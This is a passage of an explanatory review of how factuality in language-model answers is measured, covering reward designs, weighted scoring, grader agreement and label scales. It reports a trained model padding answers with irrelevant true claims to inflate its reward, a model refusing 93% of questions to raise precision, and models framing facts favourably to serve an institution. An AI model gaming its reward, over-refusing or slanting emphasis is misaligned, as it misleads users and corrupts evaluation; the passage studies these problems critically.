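FactGRPO raised precision slightly but made answers less detailed, although its inventors had reported gains in both. FAITH's biographies shrank to about three words, and its F1@K fell to almost zero. The released FactAlign model made fewer unsupported claims and more supported ones, so higher precision doesn't have to mean less detail. But the team's own attempt to retrain FactAlign made its F1@K worse.

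A similar effect appeared on short questions. On 500 SimpleQA questions, the released model of a fourth method, KnowRL, raised its accuracy on the questions it answered from 2.0% to 5.7%. But it refused 93% of the questions, and its number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

The trained model also padded its answers. The main part of FactGRPO's reward is S / (1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims, so an answer with one supported claim earns 0.5 and an answer with 20 earns 0.95. When asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, the model said it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do, which earned 0.93 for factuality. About two fifths of the long biographies in the study contained true but irrelevant claims. Removing such claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15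 on general instructions.

The scoring choices affected the results more than the training did. The untrained model's F1@K for the same biographies was 0.44 with K = 5 and 0.33 with K = 29. Checking the model's claims against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered its precision from 35% to 14% and changed the ranking of the methods. Two authors labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the claims VeriScore had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so its precision figures are probably too low.

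The study doesn't prove that the original gains were false. The team trained each method only once for the shared comparison, on a model with 8 billion parameters, and gave FactGRPO about a tenth of its original training steps.

### True claims that mislead together

An answer can mislead even if every claim in it is true. Suppose someone who has just taken the maximum dose of paracetamol asks whether to take a cold remedy as well. The model replies that pharmacies sell the remedy without a prescription, that it clears a blocked nose and that millions of people use it. These claims are all true, so the answer's precision is 100%, but it doesn't mention that the remedy also contains paracetamol.

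*Beware of deception* (2023) calls such half-truths "lies of omission". One of its examples is a claim that electronic gadgets will be mandatory for a census, which leaves out that the government will provide them. The fact-checking site PolitiFact uses its "half true" label partly for such claims. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) describes the label as covering statements that are partially accurate but leave out important details or take things out of context. The label can therefore apply to a statement with no false part, unlike an answer that is half true because it gets only one of two facts right.

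Weighting the claims in the answer can't solve this problem, because if all of them are true, their weighted average is 100% whatever the weights. The missing fact has to come from outside the answer. *Latent Causal Void* (2026), for example, looks for misleading news by comparing an article with related material and stating what the article omits.

A list of reference facts can do the same job. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, build such lists from retrieved documents. A model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic, and the two ratings combine into a weight. Then:

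weighted recall = total weight of the facts covered / total weight of all reference facts

Suppose the list for the cold remedy contains the warning about paracetamol, with a weight of 1, and the three facts the model gave, each with a weight of 0.25. Ordinary recall is 3/4, or 75%, and weighted recall is 0.75/1.75, or 43%. But the weighting works only if the documents mention the ingredient and the rating model rates the warning as important for someone who has already taken the maximum dose.

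An answer that includes every important fact may still mislead. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) separates omission from "pragmatic distortion", in which true statements mislead through framing or emphasis. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) measured both in *JANUS*. They wrote 160 scenarios in which someone faces a decision, such as whether to enrol on a course, and gave models three favourable and three adverse facts for each. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one on behalf of an institution that wanted a particular outcome.

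Having a goal hardly ever made the 12 model configurations leave out more adverse facts, and the largest shift was about a tenth of a fact per summary. Instead, they put favourable facts earlier and used more favourable language. Describing a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900", for example, keeps the number but makes it sound small. A recall measure would give summaries written with and without a goal nearly the same score. With only six facts to include, though, the models had little reason to omit any, and omission may be more common when they summarise longer material.

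### What the weights decide

Weights do help when an important claim is present and wrong. Let the dose in the paracetamol answer have a weight of w and the other nine claims a weight of 1 each. Weighted precision is then:

9 / (9 + w)

This gives 90% for w = 1, 50% for w = 9 and 10% for w = 81. Someone has to decide which of these scores the answer deserves. Padding can also still inflate the score. With w = 9, adding 90 more obvious truths raises it from 50% to 92%. A rule that fails any answer with a vital error prevents this, but someone still has to decide which claims are vital.

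Wanner and colleagues leave open where the weights should come from, but suggest they may depend on the topic and on what users want. Chen and colleagues first decided that an answer with only the critical content should get roughly a passing score, then set GAMUT's weights to produce that result.

The weights therefore depend on a judgment about which claims matter most. Weighting is still better than counting all claims equally, which is also a judgment and treats the dose of a drug as no more important than whether it comes as a syrup. If a benchmark publishes the separate scores, readers can try other weights. In GAMUT's results, weighting the three tiers equally would cut Claude Opus 4.8's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1.3 points to about 0.3. On the valuable tier alone, Claude Opus 4.8 would drop from third place to fifth.

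## How reliably people and models apply finer scales

A label such as "mostly true" is useful only if different graders give it to roughly the same claims. Journalists who check politicians' statements have used such labels for years, so their ratings are a good test of whether graders agree. PolitiFact has six ratings: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false and "pants on fire". The Washington Post's former Fact Checker column gave true statements a "Geppetto Checkmark" and others one to four "Pinocchios".

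### Agreement beyond chance

Two graders will sometimes agree by luck, especially if they have few labels to choose from. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the graders would match if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Suppose two graders each mark 50 of 100 answers correct and 50 incorrect. Random labels would match 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of the time. If the graders actually match on 80 answers, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

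The result depends heavily on how common each label is:

| Answers each grader marks correct | Actual agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 97 of 100 | 94% | 94.2% | −0.03 |

The graders in the last row agree most often and have the lowest kappa. *Dataset search in biodiversity research* describes this as a paradox of the statistic. The low kappa makes some sense here, because each grader marked three answers incorrect and none of them were the same. Still, a kappa is hard to interpret without the raw agreement and the label counts.

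Ordinary kappa also counts a disagreement between "true" and "mostly true" as heavily as one between "true" and "false". Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that works for any number of graders, can give the smaller disagreement less weight.

### What fact-checkers agree on

The political scientist Chloe Lim compared PolitiFact's and the Post's ratings of statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential election. The published study drew on 1,178 PolitiFact articles and 325 from the Post, according to an appendix by Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), and only 77 claims appeared in both. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, reports that the two organisations agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements in the "half true" to "mostly false" range. Kappa was 0.52 in a 2017 draft, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's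 *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017). The published figure appears to be 0.47, the number *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* gives for a comparison of well-known fact-checkers.

The draft got attention for a more dramatic result, that 14 of 70 claims received "completely opposite" ratings. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute's news site, checked the underlying table and found no such cases. On a five-point scale, no claim rated most accurate by one organisation got either of the two least accurate ratings from the other. Lim had split each scale into true and false, with "half true" and "two Pinocchios" counted as true. Four claims that PolitiFact called "mostly false" and the Post gave two Pinocchios were therefore classed as opposites, although the ratings were adjacent.

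Michelle Amazeen, who studies mass communication, had found much higher agreement on television advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 campaigns. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* gives agreement rates of 95% to 100% for 150 claims in advertisements from those years, each checked by at least two of three organisations. But Amazeen treated every degree of inaccuracy as the same because, she told Poynter, the organisations' scales didn't match. One Pinocchio, for example, did not consistently correspond to "mostly true". Her result is therefore good evidence that fact-checkers agree on whether a claim contains something inaccurate, but it can't show whether they agree on how inaccurate the claim is.

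The political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler had made a more basic criticism in 2013. They argued that fact-checkers often give one rating to a statement that contains several facts, that they rate predictions about events that haven't happened yet, and that they wrongly assume facts leave no room for interpretation. High agreement between fact-checkers doesn't answer this criticism, because two organisations can make the same mistake.

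*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared the Post's and PolitiFact's ratings of statements that Donald Trump made as president. For the 109 statements that both rated, the correlation was 0.45, where 1 would mean that the ratings rose and fell exactly together and 0 that they were unrelated. The organisations almost always agreed about "pants on fire" statements, but "half true" statements had what looked like a random mix of Pinocchios. For example, the Post gave four Pinocchios to Trump's claim to have won awards for environmental protection, while PolitiFact rated it "half true" because he had once received an award for donating land.

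The correlation is probably lower than it would be for a full range of claims, since the Post's database contained only statements with two or more Pinocchios. Markowitz and colleagues also report nearly complete agreement on whether statements were true or false, though that is harder to judge from this comparison. Only one of the 64 statements that PolitiFact rated true or mostly true appeared in the Post's database, but the Post may never have checked some of the other 63.

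A larger comparison found 749 claims on the fact-checking site Snopes that matched claims on PolitiFact. In *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, Lee and colleagues report that 69.6% had the same rating. Merging "true" with "mostly true" and "false" with "mostly false" raised agreement only to 74.2%. They then read the 228 mismatches:

| Reason for the mismatch | Claims |
|---|---|
| The sites have different sets of ratings | 98 |
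| The sites focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| One site published before the evidence was in | 13 |
| The verdicts really conflicted | 1 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the sites agree on all but one claim, but that seems too generous as a measure of how well people apply a finer scale. One of the 59 mismatches over focus concerned a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay rise. Snopes rated it false, while PolitiFact rated it mostly false because the budgets for members' offices had gone up. The two sites agreed on the facts but disagreed about how much credit the claim deserved for them, a judgment that people using a finer scale have to make.

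Comparing organisations also mixes disagreement about claims with differences between their scales. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* avoids this by having three professional fact-checkers rate the same articles with the same categories. All three chose the same category for 49.3% of the articles, and they chose three different categories for 8.7%. A version of kappa for more than two graders was 0.38, so a shared scale isn't enough to produce high agreement.

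More recent results are no better. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts checked claims from AI-written news reports and reached an alpha of 0.39. The explanations they had to give for their verdicts showed that most disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard. One report claimed that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Two experts can know this and still disagree about whether "all" makes the claim false or only careless. Untrained people do much worse. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports alphas between 0.02 and 0.08, barely above chance, for crowd workers who rated political statements on ordered scales.

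### Merging six labels into two

LIAR, a dataset that William Yang Wang released in 2017, contains about 12,800 statements, each with one of PolitiFact's six ratings. Researchers use it to train and test automatic fact-checkers. Many merge the six ratings into two, so they have to decide whether "half true" counts as true or false. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023), which analyses a different collection of PolitiFact ratings, counts it as false, while Lim's draft counted it as true.

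This decision affects a lot of statements, because "half true" is LIAR's most common label. In the 10,240 statements set aside for training, the labels are distributed as follows:

| True | Mostly true | Half true | Mostly false | False | Pants on fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,676 | 1,962 | 2,114 | 1,654 | 1,995 | 839 |

Counting "half true" as true instead of false raises the share of true statements in the dataset from 36% to 56%. A politician whose statements are mostly half true would look honest or dishonest depending on that choice.

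Merging labels also inflates accuracy figures. A program that always guesses the most common label is right 21% of the time with six labels, but 64% of the time with two if "half true" counts as false. Wang's best model chose the correct label out of six for about 27% of the test statements. A later program that scores 65% with two labels may have learned less than Wang's, despite scoring more than twice as high.

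Reducing LIAR's six labels to two loses information. The six labels carry about 2.5 bits per statement and two labels carry at most one, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. According to Markowitz and colleagues, PolitiFact's "pants on fire" means that a claim is both inaccurate and ridiculous, so merging it with "false" removes only a judgment about ridiculousness, which a grader of facts doesn't need. Merging "half true" with "false" is more serious, because the label no longer distinguishes a partly accurate statement from a fabrication.

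Merging labels into two groups removes disagreements between neighbouring labels on the same side of the cut. It doesn't remove disagreements across the cut, and the fact-checkers' results suggest that many disagreements are of this kind. Agreement was low for both "half true" and "mostly false" in Lim's study, and the usual cuts fall just above or just below "half true".

### What confuses model graders

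Model graders can agree with each other very closely on short answers. Calderon and colleagues had graders based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 label the same 4,160 responses, and the labels matched on 98.2%. In most of the 75 or so mismatches, Gemini labelled the response "partially" or "other" and GPT-5 labelled it correct or incorrect.

| Gold answer | Response | Gemini's label | GPT-5's label |
|---|---|---|---|
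| Kasur District | Kasur | Correct | Partially |
| Swaminarayan Akshardham (a temple) | Akshardham | Partially | Correct |
| Fredrick Allen Hampton | The Black Panther Party | Partially | Incorrect |
| Elephant Wall | Perimeter Wall | Other | Incorrect |
| 159.2 million | Approximately 160 million | Correct | Incorrect |

The first two rows show that neither grader was consistently stricter. Both responses shorten a name, and each grader accepted the one that the other marked down. Calderon and colleagues usually preferred Gemini's label, but they had tuned the instructions on Gemini.

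The high overall figure is weak evidence that the middle labels are reliable. "Partially" and "other" made up less than 5% of responses in the whole study. If the sample had the same mix, it contained at most about 200 of them, so 75 mismatches could affect more than a third. This hardly matters for the study's benchmark, which leaves both labels out of the score. It would matter for a benchmark that gave "partially" half a point, because the score would then depend on the least reliable label.

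When Haas and colleagues had a model grade SimpleQA Verified responses repeatedly, the grades varied most on four kinds of response:

- The response is right but adds information or corrects the question. Asked who governed Assam from February to May 1949, a model gave the right name and added that the governor had stayed in office until 1950.
- The response gives a number that is close to the gold answer.
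- The response claims that the information doesn't exist or is hard to find. One model couldn't find a Colombian footballer whose full name the question asked for.
- The response hedges or pushes back. Asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in a department, a model replied that the show never gives an exact number. The gold answer is 7.

In the first two cases the grades switched between correct and incorrect, and in the other two the grader was inconsistent about whether the model had attempted an answer. Only the close number is a matter of degree. The *Severance* response makes a definite claim that the show doesn't give the number, and the gold answer implies that this claim is false, so a "partially correct" label wouldn't fit. Better instructions about what counts as an attempt would help more than a finer scale.

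### Two labels against four

In research on search engines, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested finer labels directly. For *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, they asked four small open models how relevant passages were to a search query. Judging relevance is different from judging whether a claim is true, but the grading problem is similar. The models used either two labels or four, from "non-relevant" to "perfectly relevant", and the table gives their kappa with human graders on two sets of queries.

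| Model | 2019 queries, two labels | 2019 queries, four labels | 2020 queries, two labels | 2020 queries, four labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.246 | 0.107 | 0.163 | 0.088 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.304 | 0.163 | 0.265 | 0.149 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.369 | 0.150 | 0.293 | 0.140 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.421 | 0.215 | 0.338 | 0.235 |

Kappa was lower with four labels in every case. Some of that drop would occur even if the models judged the passages equally well both times. Suppose two graders sort 100 claims into true, partly true and false. They agree on 30 true, 20 partly true and 30 false claims. Of the other 20, they split ten between "true" and "partly true" and ten between "partly true" and "false", with each grader choosing the higher label in half of each ten. Kappa is 0.70. Merging "partly true" with "false" afterwards, without changing either grader's judgments, turns ten of the mismatches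 into agreements and raises kappa to 0.78.

When Yu and colleagues merged their models' four labels into two, the models overrated fewer passages than when the instructions offered only two. One explanation is that a model limited to yes or no marks a passage as relevant when it is merely on the topic, while a model with four labels can mark it "related", which the merger counts as not relevant. The two-label instructions may also have set a lower standard for relevance, so the result doesn't prove that finer labels improve judgment, but it does suggest that asking for finer labels and merging them later needn't make the coarse verdicts worse. All four models are small, and stronger models might behave differently.

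### Planting errors on purpose

Agreement between graders can't show that a score is right, since they may share a bias. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) tested scores against errors they had planted. They took 100 questions with paragraph-length answers and had a model write five versions of each answer, numbered from level 0 to level 4. Level 0 was a faithful paraphrase, and each higher level added more false details. For example, in a paragraph about American independence, level 1 changes the date from July 4 to August 5, and level 2 also changes the year.

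If a scoring method works, its scores should fall as the level rises, so the correlation should be close to −1. The table gives Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, and Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently they put the answers in the right order.

| Method | Grading model | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole answer | Six open models | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
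| Claim by claim (RAGAS, a widely used tool) | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Claim by claim, with a separate classifier | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| Claim by claim, with a separate classifier | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |

Splitting the answer into claims did better than asking a model for one overall score. Llama 3.3 70B allows the fairest comparison because it was used in both methods. Its Pearson correlation was −0.74 when it scored whole answers and −0.83 when it split them into claims for the classifier. The experiments came from a 2025 workshop paper, so the grading models were already old when this paper appeared in September 2026. Current models may do better at either task.

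The test also favours methods that count errors, because the levels are based on how many details are wrong. The question behind the independence example is "Who did the United States win its independence from?" The answer stays British through level 3 and becomes Spanish only at level 4. A grader that gave full marks to levels 0 to 3 and none to level 4 would correlate less well with the levels, even though it would be scoring what the user asked. The correlations show that claim-by-claim methods track the number of errors well, but the results on falsified key facts in VITALERRORS suggest that they often don't track how serious the errors are.

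Gharsallah and colleagues also had two people compare the model's planted errors with errors that an expert had written. The two gave the same verdict on 41 of 80 pairs, when chance would produce about 36, so kappa was only 0.11. But in just two of the 39 mismatches, one person preferred the model's version and the other preferred the expert's. In the other 37, at least one person called the versions equally good or equally bad. The low kappa therefore came mostly from the middle of the scale, as it did with the fact-checkers.

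### Noise against lost information

The evidence so far seems to favour two labels, but statisticians have a strong argument against using only two. Jacob Cohen, who invented kappa, pointed out in 1983 that splitting a measurement into two categories discards information, which weakens its correlation with other variables.

The size of the loss is easy to work out for a measurement with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let x be a claim's accuracy, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Give the claim a label of +1 if x is above the median and −1 if it is below. Both x and the label then have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so their correlation is the average of x times the label. That is just the average distance of x from 0:

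correlation = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80

If accuracy is linearly related to something else, such as users' satisfaction, the correlation between them shrinks by the same factor, for example from 0.50 to 0.40. A researcher would need roughly 57% more claims to make up for the lost precision.

This lets us compare a noisy fine scale with an error-free coarse one. Suppose each grader's fine score is the real accuracy plus random error, and two graders' scores correlate at r. Each grader's score then correlates with the real accuracy at √r. An error-free two-way label correlates with the real accuracy at 0.80, so the fine scale is more informative if r is above 0.80², or about 0.64.

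The three fact-checkers in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* chose categories and also gave ratings that combined into an overall accuracy score. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.62, which made one fact-checker's score about as informative as a perfect true-or-false label. Since no real grader's true-or-false labels are perfect, the finer scores were probably better than such labels would have been, even though the same fact-checkers' kappa on categories was a modest 0.38.

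The calculation assumes that accuracy follows a bell curve, which may be reasonable for news articles but not for short answers. A stated birth date, for example, is usually either right or wrong. If nearly all answers are like this, a two-way label loses very little information, and a finer scale mainly gives graders more chances to disagree. The calculation also assumes that the graders' errors are independent. If fact-checkers share a bias, the correlation between their scores will overstate how accurate they are.

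Random grading errors matter less as a benchmark gets longer, because they tend to cancel out. If each grade is off by 0.3 on average in a random direction, the mean of 1,000 grades is off by only about 0.01. Differences in strictness don't cancel out. Suppose 30% of a model's claims are partly true, and one grader gives such claims 0.6 while another gives them 0.4. The model's average will then differ between the two graders by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, or six points, however many claims there are. Strictness is the more realistic worry, since it was the main source of disagreement among the experts in *NewsBench*. A benchmark can reduce this problem by using the same grader for every model, though a strict grader will still favour models with few partly true claims.

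### How three graders produce two thirds

A benchmark can also produce in-between scores without in-between labels. FACTS Parametric grades each response three times and averages the results. If a correct grade counts as 1 and any other grade as 0, a response can score 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

A score of 2/3 means that two of the three grades were "correct" and one was "incorrect". It doesn't measure how much of the answer is right. Suppose the gold answer is "Kasur District" and the response is "Kasur". If one of the grades is "incorrect", the response scores 2/3, although it is entirely right. If a question asks for a company's three founders and a response names only two, all three grades will be "incorrect" under instructions that treat incomplete answers as incorrect. The response then scores 0, although it gives two thirds of the names.

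Such scores will be common even with a good grader. If the grader marks a right answer correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of exactly one wrong grade out of three is:

3 × 0.95² × 0.05 ≈ 0.14

About one right answer in seven would therefore score 2/3. If the grader is completely undecided about a response, that response has a 75% chance of scoring 1/3 or 2/3.

Averaging is still worthwhile because it makes the final score depend less on chance variation in any single grade. But it can't remove an error the grader makes every time. If the instructions lead the grader to reject every shortened name, "Kasur" will score 0 out of 3, and the unanimous verdict will look more reliable than a split one.

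The split grades are most useful for choosing which responses a person should read, which is how Haas and colleagues used theirs. Reporting an average of 2/3 in the final results would have hidden the problems they found.
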